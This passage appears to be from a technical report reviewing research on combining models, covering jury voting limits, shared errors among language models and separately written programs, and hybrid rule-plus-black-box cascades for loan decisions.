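The effective number of votes uses only the correlations between pairs of jurors. Chen (2026) argues in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the limit on a jury's accuracy depends instead on the all-wrong rate, which is the share of cases that every juror gets wrong. A majority vote, a weighted vote, a cascade and a router (a program that picks one model for each case) all return an answer that some juror gave. If every juror is wrong, the returned answer is wrong too, so none of these systems can be more accurate than one minus the all-wrong rate.

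The largest possible gain over the best juror is therefore the share of cases that juror gets wrong minus the all-wrong rate. On MNLI, Kohli's best juror was wrong on 28.2% of items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one juror gave one would have gained 23.1 percentage points, while the majority vote gained 0.2. This limit doesn't apply to a rule that can return an answer no juror gave, such as a stacked model that has learned to refuse certain loans that all three jurors approve.

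With three or more jurors, pairwise correlations don't determine the all-wrong rate. Chen proves this with jurors who are each wrong half the time. Jurors A and B err independently, so the four combinations in the table are equally likely. In the "even" jury, C is wrong when exactly one of A and B is wrong (exclusive-or). In the "odd" jury, C is wrong when A and B are both right or both wrong. The names refer to whether the number of errors on each case is even or odd.

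| A | B | C in the even jury | C in the odd jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | wrong |
| right | wrong | wrong | right |
| wrong | right | wrong | right |
| wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

In both juries, each juror is wrong half the time and no two jurors' errors are correlated, so the formula gives three effective votes for each jury. But the even jury has a ceiling of 100% because its jurors are never all wrong at once, while the odd jury has a ceiling of 75% because its jurors are all wrong a quarter of the time.

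The ranking of the two juries reverses under majority voting. The even jury's majority is right in only one row out of four, because its errors always come in pairs. The odd jury's majority is right in three rows, the most its ceiling allows. A low all-wrong rate therefore means that at least one member is usually right, but the majority may still be wrong.

Chen then measured the all-wrong rate on several tasks, including MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The pool had up to 67 models, including the strongest available in June 2026.

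| Task | Models | Cases all models got wrong | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (up to 3%) |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

These counts are small, so the intervals are wide. The mathematics result is the least uncertain, and its all-wrong rate was about two and a half times what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Chen attributes this to problems that make every model fail. Suppose 5% of problems do this, and each model errs independently on 20% of the rest. Three models are then all wrong on 5.8% of problems and nine on 5.0%, and adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%.

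The two GPQA rows use the same pool of questions, with and without answer options. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so at least one of 52 models will almost always choose the right letter. Without options, lucky guesses are rare. The free-response run also used fewer models, which by itself makes it more likely that all of them fail, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The count also depends on how the answers are marked. Chen used five language models as markers, and the count falls from 10 to 3 if one marker's approval is enough and rises to 19 if all five must approve.

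Chen's voting results were mostly negative. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard set of questions, and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. A router that learned from past questions captured about 9% of the possible gain on the easier mix, but the margin of error included zero. Three more sophisticated routers captured none.

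### Different models against repeated sampling

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports much better results for juries, measured against a different baseline. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and each method had to pick one. Repeated sampling picked the most common answer among the 12. The jury consisted of three models from other companies, which each solved the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions. The jury picked whichever of the 12 answers the most jurors had reached.

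The jury picked a correct answer on 72.6% of 674 olympiad problems, compared with 65.4% for repeated sampling. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question, the jury scored 46.2% and repeated sampling 43.8%. On GPQA, the jury's lead of 2.6 points was within the margin of error. The largest gain was 20 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but that was only six more correct answers out of 30.

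The effective number of votes helps explain why different models did better than repeated samples of one model. Liu measured a mean error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. By Kish's formula, 32 samples of one model are equivalent to 1.45 independent votes, while four models from different families are equivalent to 1.66. When the four models answered the AIME problems directly, their vote was correct on 70.0% of the problems, compared with 43.3% for 32 samples of Qwen3-235B.

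That comparison also favours the jury because its other members include stronger models. Leaving Qwen3-235B out of the vote raised the jury's accuracy to about 77%. Liu therefore also compared juries of different models with repeated samples of the same models, which kept the members' average accuracy equal. The mixed juries scored 12 to 17 points higher on the 2024 AIME, but on the 2025 AIME and GPQA they scored between 0.8 points lower and 3.6 points higher. In a similar test by Chen on MMLU-Pro, three different models of similar accuracy beat three samples of the best one by 2.7 points on average. Mixing models seems to help when they are about equally accurate, but the gain is modest except on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME.

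Liu also derived a formula for the share of cases on which all the jurors give the same wrong answer. These are the errors that no check for disagreement can catch. Let *p* be the jurors' average accuracy, *r* their error correlation and *s* the probability that a juror who errs gives the most popular wrong answer. With *k* jurors and c = 1/r − 1, the share is:

sᵏ × Π ((1 − p)c + j)/(c + j), multiplied over j = 0 to k − 1

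The product is the probability that all the jurors err. It comes from assuming that cases vary in difficulty just enough to produce the correlation *r*. The factor sᵏ is the probability that, if all the jurors err, they all choose the same popular wrong answer.

For example, if three jurors are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, *c* is 1.5. The probability that all three err is then (0.3/1.5) × (1.3/2.5) × (2.3/3.5) = 6.8%, compared with 0.8% if they were independent. When half of all wrong answers fall on the most popular one, sᵏ is one-eighth, and the jurors agree on a wrong answer in 0.9% of cases. When only one wrong answer is possible, as when deciding whether to approve a loan, *s* is 1 and the figure stays at 6.8%.

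Liu concludes that models share few errors in mathematics but more in multiple-choice science. Four jurors agreed on a wrong answer on none of the 60 AIME problems and 0.4% of MATH-500, compared with 3.0% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro. But the difference between subjects is less clear than this, because the rate on olympiad mathematics problems was 4.0%, higher than on GPQA. The GPQA rate also comes from just six shared errors, and in two of them the jurors were right but the marking program marked their answer wrong. Liu describes GPQA as multiple choice, yet the answers quoted from it are free text. On one question, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

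MMLU-Pro is the outlier, and Liu attributes its high rate to the fixed options, which make wrong answers coincide. The formula above predicts a rate of 41.1% for MMLU-Pro, which is far too high, because it assumes only one popular wrong answer. A version that allows for several predicts 15.5%. Because wrong answers coincide more often on MMLU-Pro, a unanimous jury was right only 70.2% of the time there, compared with 99.5% on MATH-500.

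### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's lead over each of the other models was statistically significant.

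The jury could have scored at most 98.4%, the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly, but it fell more than 14 points short. Manrique and colleagues attribute this gap to shared misconceptions, since the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They conclude that reliability has to come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus.

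The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. With four options and 15 models, some of the 98.4% must come from lucky guesses, and no combining rule could separate those from knowledge. The vote also gave equal weight to models whose accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues don't report a weighted vote, which might have come closer to the best model's accuracy. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, since several referred to a document the models hadn't seen and one had an error in an answer option.

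### Baselines and answer formats

Much of the conflict between these results comes from differences in the baselines the juries were compared with. The table shows each jury's gain or loss in percentage points, with a dash where the source gives no comparison.

| Jury | Against the average juror | Against the best juror | Against repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models, MNLI | +4.5 | +0.2 | – |
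| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models, Colombian law | +9.7 | −6.2 | – |
| Liu, olympiad problems | – | – | +7.2 |
| Liu, four models, programming | – | −2.4 | – |
| Chen, three similar models, MMLU-Pro | – | – | +2.7 |

The juries beat the average juror and repeated sampling, but mostly not the best juror. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength, but argues that voting is useful because it needs no labels and users rarely know in advance which model is best. This is a good argument for someone with a new task and no past cases, but a lender with thousands of repaid and defaulted loans can find the best juror by testing.

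*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), the paper that made such panels popular, used yet another baseline. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere had three small models mark answers to questions, and compared the panel with GPT-4, a larger model that wasn't a member. The panel agreed with human markers more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. It also beat its best member on two of three question sets, by tiny margins, and lost to it on the third. But GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task. On one set, telling it not to overthink raised its agreement with the human markers from 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect, and the panel scored 0.76. The paper showed that a cheap panel could replace an expensive judge, but not that a panel reliably beats its best member.

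The answer format also matters, because wrong answers to open-ended questions tend to differ from one another. If two of four jurors find the right number and the other two make different mistakes, the right answer wins with two votes, since each wrong answer gets only one. On a yes-or-no question, the same jurors would tie. The format also explains how all of Chen's models could fail on 5.2% of MATH-500 problems while Liu's jurors agreed on a wrong answer on only 0.4%. Chen counted every problem that no model solved, even when the wrong answers differed, while Liu counted only those on which the jurors gave the same wrong answer.

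Loan decisions have the least favourable format for a jury because the only options are to approve or refuse, so there is only one possible wrong answer. If the tree, the points score and the network all misjudge an applicant, they must all have given the same answer, and neither a vote nor a check for disagreement can reveal the mistake. The lender discovers some of these errors later, when a loan that all three approved goes into default. It never learns which of the applicants refused by all three would have repaid.

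## Whether differently built models make different errors

A mixed jury depends on differently built models making different mistakes. Software engineers relied on this idea long before anyone applied it to AI models, and one of their experiments is the classic test of it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program for the same task without consulting one another. The system runs all the programs on every input and uses the majority result. Some systems use only two programs and go to a safe state when the results differ, as on one Swedish railway, where the signals turned red.

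The method's promised reliability depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against those of a trusted reference program.

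Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Programs from different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all 323 as well.

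About half of the faults affected two or more programs. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle was zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts.

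Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that the average majority vote of three programs was still about ten times as reliable as the average single program. However, some trios were less reliable than some single programs. Six programs never failed, and no vote could have beaten them, so this jury, too, compares much better with its average member than with its best.

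Two recent studies repeated the test with programs written by AI. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to a range of coding agents, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a vote of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought that ambiguity had caused none of the shared faults in their experiment.

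In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or prompt.

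### Why hard cases produce shared errors

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common except the task. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, the model starts from the difficulty of each input *x*, written θ(x). This is the probability that a newly written program fails on that input. Two separately written programs both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

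P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is the rate of joint failure if the programs failed independently. The second is positive unless every input is equally hard, in which case it is zero. So when inputs differ in difficulty, even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

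The same reasoning applies to models that assess loans. Suppose self-employed people make up a fifth of applicants, and two models are each wrong on 50% of them but on only 5% of everyone else. Each model is then wrong on 14% of applications. If their errors were independent across all applications, both would be wrong on 0.14² = 2.0% of them. Instead, both are wrong on 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 5.2%, even though their errors are independent within each group.

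Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. This is called forced diversity, and it is the closest equivalent to mixing a decision tree with a neural network. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A for one and θ_B for the other:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

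The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to make errors on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the network makes more errors on self-employed applicants, while the tree makes more errors on applicants who are new to the country, a separate fifth of the total. Each is still wrong on 14% of applications, but both are wrong on only 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.2%, compared with about 2% if their errors were independent.

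The strongest theoretical argument for a mixed jury depends on negative covariance, which seems to be rare in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case "rather a contrived one."

Forced diversity can also make a system less reliable. If the second method is much less accurate than the first, two programs made by different methods can fail together more often than two made by the better method. The equation covers only systems that fail when both programs fail. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for a majority vote of three. Littlewood and colleagues add that three equally accurate methods can produce a less reliable majority vote than one method used three times. This can happen if the different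 methods tend to fail in pairs, since two wrong votes decide the result.

### Judges that return only probabilities

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether current AI models with different designs make different errors. It compared two kinds of automatic judge that grade texts against written criteria. Language-model judges reason before they answer and explain their verdicts, while decision models return only a probability for each permitted answer, like an ordinary classifier. The decision models were Jev, from TypeSafe, and Decider, from Perplexity. The language models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper ranges.

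All five models judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, from nine collections that people had already graded, including chemistry answers, chatbot replies and essays by language learners. Comparing each decision model with the three language models on every collection gives 27 comparisons for each decision model. Jev was significantly less accurate than the language model in four of its comparisons and Decider in five, and each was significantly more accurate in at least as many.

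The decision models were also far cheaper. Jev graded everything in 29 seconds for about six cents. When the language models judged one criterion at a time, they cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 30 to 220 times as long. When they judged all the criteria for a text together, they cost 16 to 182 times as much.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took each decision model's 12 most confident errors in each of the seven collections graded on a scale. With three language models, this gave 252 verdicts per decision model. They estimated how often independent judges would repeat an error by counting how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human grade.

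| Decision model | Language-model verdicts repeating its error | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of Decider's. The confident errors are an extreme sample, but language models also repeated Jev's errors as a whole more often than expected in every collection, by 9 to 34 percentage points.

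Some of these errors may be defensible. In the collections with several human graders, the graders disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Jev and the language models also graded more harshly than people did in six of the seven collections. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human graders followed conventions missing from the written criteria, so any judge working only from those criteria might make the same mistakes. This explanation fits Decider less well, because Decider was harsher than people in only four collections.

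The two designs are also less different than they seem. Decider is a fine-tuned language model, built on Qwen3.8-27B, and some of its training examples were labeled by a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed what Jev was trained on. The experiment shows that changing the form of a model's output doesn't ensure different errors. Because both decision models are black boxes, it can't show whether a short points score would make the same errors as a network.

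Because the models shared errors, combining them could add little accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades in which a decision model decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. A cascade can be more accurate than the language model alone only if the decision model correctly decides some cases that the language model would have gotten wrong. There were few such cases with Jev, at most 14 in the best cascade for any collection graded on a scale.

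With thresholds chosen on separate data, the cascades that started with Jev ranged from 7.3 points less accurate than the best single judge to 1.5 points more accurate. Even with the most favourable thresholds, chosen on the test cases themselves, they gained at most 2.7 points with the cheaper language models. The cascades that started with Decider gained at most 1.7 points, partly because Decider alone was already the best judge on most collections. On the learners' essays, the Decider cascade was 17.4 points more accurate than the language model it used, but Decider was more accurate still when the questions were put to it in a different way.

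Rao and Callison-Burch found that the median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best judge. However, cascades starting with Jev could match the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of the nine collections.

### The false-agreement formula

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) distinguish two reasons why jurors accept the same false claim. Each juror may make so many errors that some overlap by chance, or their errors may be correlated. In lending, for example, two jurors falsely agree when both accept the claim "this applicant will repay" and the applicant later defaults.

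Consider only the claims that are false. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of them that each juror wrongly accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between the two jurors' errors. Write each juror's result as 1 if it accepts a false claim and 0 if it rejects it. The covariance of these results is the rate at which both jurors err minus the rate expected by chance:

covariance = P(both err) − p₁p₂

By definition, the covariance is also the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of a result that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise is √(p(1 − p)). Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives:

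false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two jurors each err on 10% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both err on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds the correlation times the two standard deviations, which are each √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, or 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percentage points. Both jurors then err on 3.7% of false claims, nearly four times the independent rate.

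The formula also shows what a lender gives up by choosing a less accurate juror because it is built differently. In the table below, the first juror's error rate is always 10%.

| Second juror's error rate | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 25% | 0.1 | 3.8% |

Reducing the correlation between the jurors' errors from 0.3 to 0.1 nearly halves false agreement if the new juror is as accurate as the old one. If the new juror's error rate is 25%, the benefit disappears. An interpretable model therefore makes agreement more trustworthy only if it is reasonably accurate as well as different.

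### Reading a model's internals

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether jurors share fewer errors when they use information from inside the models. They used 15 language models whose internals are public and claims from five datasets. For each model, they compared its yes-or-no answers with the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the numbers inside the network. Two models might reach the same wrong answer through different internal computations, so their probes could in principle make more independent errors.

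The models tended to answer yes too often, which would have made the probes look better than they were. Gorbett and colleagues therefore adjusted each model's answer threshold so that the model accepted as many claims as its probe did. The table splits the resulting false agreement into the formula's two terms, each given as a share of false claims.

| Source of false agreement | Yes-or-no answers | Probes |
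|---|---|---|
| Chance overlap (p₁p₂) | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Error correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the first term, because the probes made fewer errors. Their errors were about as correlated as those of the answers, at 0.28 and 0.25, a difference within the margin of error. With a second type of probe, the errors were clearly more correlated than those of the answers. The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled claims and the models answered without such training.

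Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, made little difference either. With the first type of probe, it reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second type, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would learn far more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made each model.

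### Catching shared errors without labels

The formula requires labelled cases, but Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that works without them. They give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one of these is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, and nobody needs to know which one that is.

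The rate of false agreement is at least the share of pairs on which this happens. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. The check finds these six, so the rate is at least 6%. It misses the other four because at least one model rejected the true claim, and without labels that model's consistent answers can't be distinguished from correct ones.

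After the correction for answering yes too often, the check found between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' answers, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 77% of those in the probes' answers. Training a probe on both claims in each pair makes its answers to them more consistent, so the check misses more of its remaining errors.

This limits the check's use in the loan example. The tree, the points score and the network each predict either repayment or default for an applicant, never both. No model's output can be self-contradictory, so the check would miss every error the models share.

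Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find the claims on which two probes falsely agreed. One method ranked the agreed claims by how close the less certain probe's score was to the threshold for changing its verdict. Among the 10% of claims closest to the threshold, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. The second model contributed little, since the better probe's uncertainty alone worked slightly better than both probes' uncertainty combined. That uncertainty is still useful for deciding which claims a person should review.

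### Measures of diversity

If a jury is useful because its members make different errors, one way to choose jurors is to measure how much they differ and pick the most diverse group. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested ten measures of diversity. These included the correlation between two jurors' errors, the share of cases on which exactly one of the two is right, and the share on which both are wrong, called the double-fault measure.

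In a simulation where all jurors were about equally accurate and every pair was about equally correlated, the measures had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the jury's gain over its best member (1 would mean the rankings match perfectly). The measures did less well when some pairs could be more correlated than others. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 patterns of right and wrong answers for three jurors who were each right on 18 of 30 cases. For most of the measures, the rank correlation with the majority's accuracy was only about 0.5.

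In one of these juries, the majority was right on only 17 cases, one fewer than each juror alone. This happened even though the jury's average error correlation was slightly negative (−0.06), which most people would take as a sign of excellent diversity. On eight cases, only the third juror was right, and the other two outvoted it.

Diversity measures predicted a jury's gain less well on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker trained simple statistical models to tell benign from malignant breast tumours. They formed 14,700 juries of three, giving each juror a different subset of the ten available measurements. None of the diversity measures had a rank correlation above 0.38 with the majority vote's gain over the best juror. The gains were small, which makes them hard to predict, but a lender would probably face the same difficulty.

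The double-fault measure did better in some of the later experiments. For groups of neural networks that classified speech sounds, its rank correlation with the majority's accuracy reached −0.95, meaning that juries with fewer double faults were nearly always more accurate. Shipp and Kuncheva found that it was one of only two measures with a reasonable link to majority-vote accuracy, which didn't surprise them because the measure partly reflects accuracy itself. More accurate jurors have fewer errors to share, as the first term of the false-agreement formula shows, and selecting jurors for diversity alone ignores this.

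### Readable models and black boxes on tabular data

The most useful evidence for the lender would be a count of how often a readable model and a black box are wrong about the same applicants. Few published studies seem to provide such a count for any tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the loan records). Researchers usually compare the models' accuracy instead. *XNNTab* (2025), for example, compares the accuracy of an interpretable neural network with that of logistic regression and several black boxes on a range of datasets, but does not report whether the models fail on the same rows.

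The error rates of two models barely limit how often both are wrong on the same case. On the home-equity loans described earlier, the points score was wrong on 26.4% of cases and the neural network on 26.9%. With those rates, the share of cases that both got wrong could be anywhere from 0% to 26.4%. If their errors were independent, it would be 7.1%.

For a yes-or-no verdict, the missing number is easy to obtain. Two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so:

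share on which both are wrong = (p₁ + p₂ − share on which they disagree) / 2

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates over all cases. If the score and the network erred independently, they would disagree on 39% of applications. If they disagreed on only 10%, both would be wrong on 21.7%, so most of each model's errors would be shared. Studies that already compare such models could report this figure without new experiments.

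Differently built models probably make many of the same errors on loan data. Some borrowers default because of an illness or a lost job that the application couldn't have predicted. Suppose 20% of applicants with a certain good record will default for such reasons. Any sensible model approves everyone with that record, so the tree, the score and the network are all wrong about the same 20%. Different designs can't remove these errors, because the information needed to avoid them isn't in the data. This might be why the different models all reached between 71% and 74% accuracy on the home-equity loans, though similar accuracy doesn't prove that they made the same errors.

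The remaining errors come from how each model uses the data, and a mixed jury has a better chance of correcting these. The two-question tree doesn't use savings, so it should make some mistakes that the network avoids. It is less clear how often the reverse happens.

Giving the models in a jury different information may help more than building them differently. Engineers similarly fit aircraft with speed instruments that work on different physical principles. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even this doesn't guarantee independent failures, because the designers of both systems may find the same situations difficult. A lender could give one model the applicant's bank transactions and another the credit history, then count the defaults that both failed to predict.

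## Dividing cases between an interpretable model and a black box

A lender with a readable model and a black box can use a cascade, in which only one model decides each application, instead of having both vote. This avoids the ties that can occur when two models vote. The usual aim is to let the readable model decide as many cases as possible without losing accuracy.

### Wang and Lin's hybrid model

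Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, start with a black box that someone has already trained and put a short set of rules in front of it. Each new case goes through up to three steps:

1. If the case meets any of the positive rules, the answer is yes.
2. Otherwise, if it meets any of the negative rules, the answer is no.
3. If no rule applies, the black box decides.

Wang and Lin call the share of cases that the rules decide the model's transparency. It is 0% for a black box alone and 100% for an interpretable model alone. Their training program looks for the rules that minimise this sum:

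error rate + α₁ × number of conditions in the rules − α₂ × transparency

The error rate is that of the whole hybrid, and the user chooses the weights α₁ and α₂. Suppose a lender sets α₁ to 0.001 and α₂ to 0.05. A new rule with two conditions that covers another 10% of applicants adds 0.002 for complexity and subtracts 0.005 for transparency. The rule is worth adding if it raises the error rate by less than 0.3 percentage points.

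The program can't try every possible set of rules, so it searches at random. It starts with no rules. At each step it removes a rule, adds one to cover more cases, or picks a case that the hybrid got wrong and changes the rules to correct it. It keeps changes that lower the sum, and early in the search it also accepts some that raise it, to avoid getting stuck. The program needs only the black box's outputs, so a lender could use it with a network whose maker keeps the details secret.

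A second version replaces the rules with a weighted sum and two thresholds, and leaves cases between the thresholds to the network, as in the earlier points-score example. If the thresholds were 3 and 9, our applicant's 7 points would fall between them, so the network alone would decide and would refuse the loan that a majority vote would have granted.

### The accuracy-transparency curve

Changing the two weights produces a range of hybrids, and plotting their accuracy against their transparency gives a curve. The table shows some of the points Wang and Lin reported for two datasets. One task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the other was to predict juvenile delinquency from a survey about exposure to violence. AdaBoost and XGBoost are black boxes that add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees.

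| Task | Model | Transparency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | AdaBoost alone | 0% | 85.6% |
| Income | Weighted sum, then AdaBoost | 39.0% | 86.1% |
| Income | Two rules, then AdaBoost | 71.6% | 85.0% |
| Income | Best decision tree alone | 100% | 85.0% |
| Delinquency | XGBoost alone | 0% | 90.4% |
| Delinquency | Two rules, then XGBoost | 80.0% | 90.6% |
| Delinquency | Best tree or rule list alone | 100% | 88.6% |

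In these hybrids the black box stays the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the cases that the rules cover:

change in accuracy = transparency × (rules' accuracy − black box's accuracy, both on the covered cases)

On the income data, the two rules lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 points, so they were about 0.8 points less accurate than AdaBoost on the cases they covered. That is a small loss for making 71.6% of the decisions readable. However, an ordinary decision tree was just as accurate as this hybrid and made every decision readable, although it could have up to 30 branches to follow. The case for the hybrid is stronger on the delinquency data, where it was two points more accurate than the best tree or rule list. It classified only about two more people correctly than XGBoost in a test set of roughly 800, so the two were effectively equal.

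The curve is sometimes steeper. When Wang and Lin predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon, accuracy fell steadily as the rules handled more cases. The best black box was right 77.4% of the time and the best interpretable model 67.8%.

Vidal and Ferry describe a related design from 2020, the interpretable companion, which is an ordered list of rules. The user can stop after any rule and pass the remaining cases to the black box. A lender can therefore choose the level of transparency after training. Training optimises the whole curve of accuracy against transparency at once.

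### When a hybrid can match or beat the black box

The rules in a hybrid can be more accurate than the black box on the cases they cover if the black box has fitted noise in its training data.

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, analysed how well a hybrid should perform on new cases. They assume that some hybrid makes no errors at all, and that the best division of cases is known in advance. Let *C* be the transparency, *M* the number of training cases, and *B* and *S* the numbers of different black boxes and simple models that training could choose from. They proved that the probability of the trained hybrid's error rate exceeding ε is at most:

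B(C + (1 − C)e^(−ε))ᴹ + S(1 − C + Ce^(−ε))ᴹ − (B − 1)Cᴹ − (S − 1)(1 − C)ᴹ

The first term covers the risk that a bad black box happens to fit all the training cases assigned to it. This risk grows with the number of possible black boxes and with transparency, because higher transparency leaves fewer cases to expose a bad one. The second term covers the same risk for the simple model, where the risk falls as transparency rises. The last two terms correct for training sets in which every case goes to the same part.

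In the examples Ferry and colleagues plotted, the bound was tightest at an intermediate transparency, which they call a "sweet spot". The best transparency is lower for a more complex black box, which needs more of the data, and higher for a larger training set.

This doesn't prove that a hybrid beats a black box. When *C* is zero, the formula gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the formula can't be used to compare a hybrid with the black box alone. Ferry and colleagues also call the bound loose and say users have to find the best transparency by experiment.

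The paper's experiments use HybridCORELS, a new program that finds the best list of rules with at least the transparency the user asks for. Earlier programs searched at random, and repeated runs with the same settings could give very different levels of transparency. One version of HybridCORELS fits the rules to a finished black box. The other trains the rules first, then trains the black box on all the data, with extra weight on the cases the rules left over. In the main experiments, an error on one of those cases counted about 2.7 times as much as an error on any other case.

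On two sets of census data, the rules could decide about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy compared with the black box alone. On records of 6,150 defendants in Florida, some hybrids were more accurate than the black box at predicting who would reoffend. One of them had three rules in front of a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees:

- no previous crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend;
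- more than five previous crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend;
- one to three previous crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.

These rules decided 42.7% of cases, and the hybrid was right on 68.1% of all cases. The improvement over the black box appeared mainly when the rules came first, so some of it may come from the black box's specialised training and not from the rules.

### Newer hybrids

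Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, use a sequence of short decision trees. Each branch of a tree ends in a prediction or passes the case to the next tree, and XGBoost decides the cases that no tree has decided. On 25 datasets, the hybrid came within two percentage points of XGBoost's accuracy while passing no more than about 40% of cases to XGBoost.

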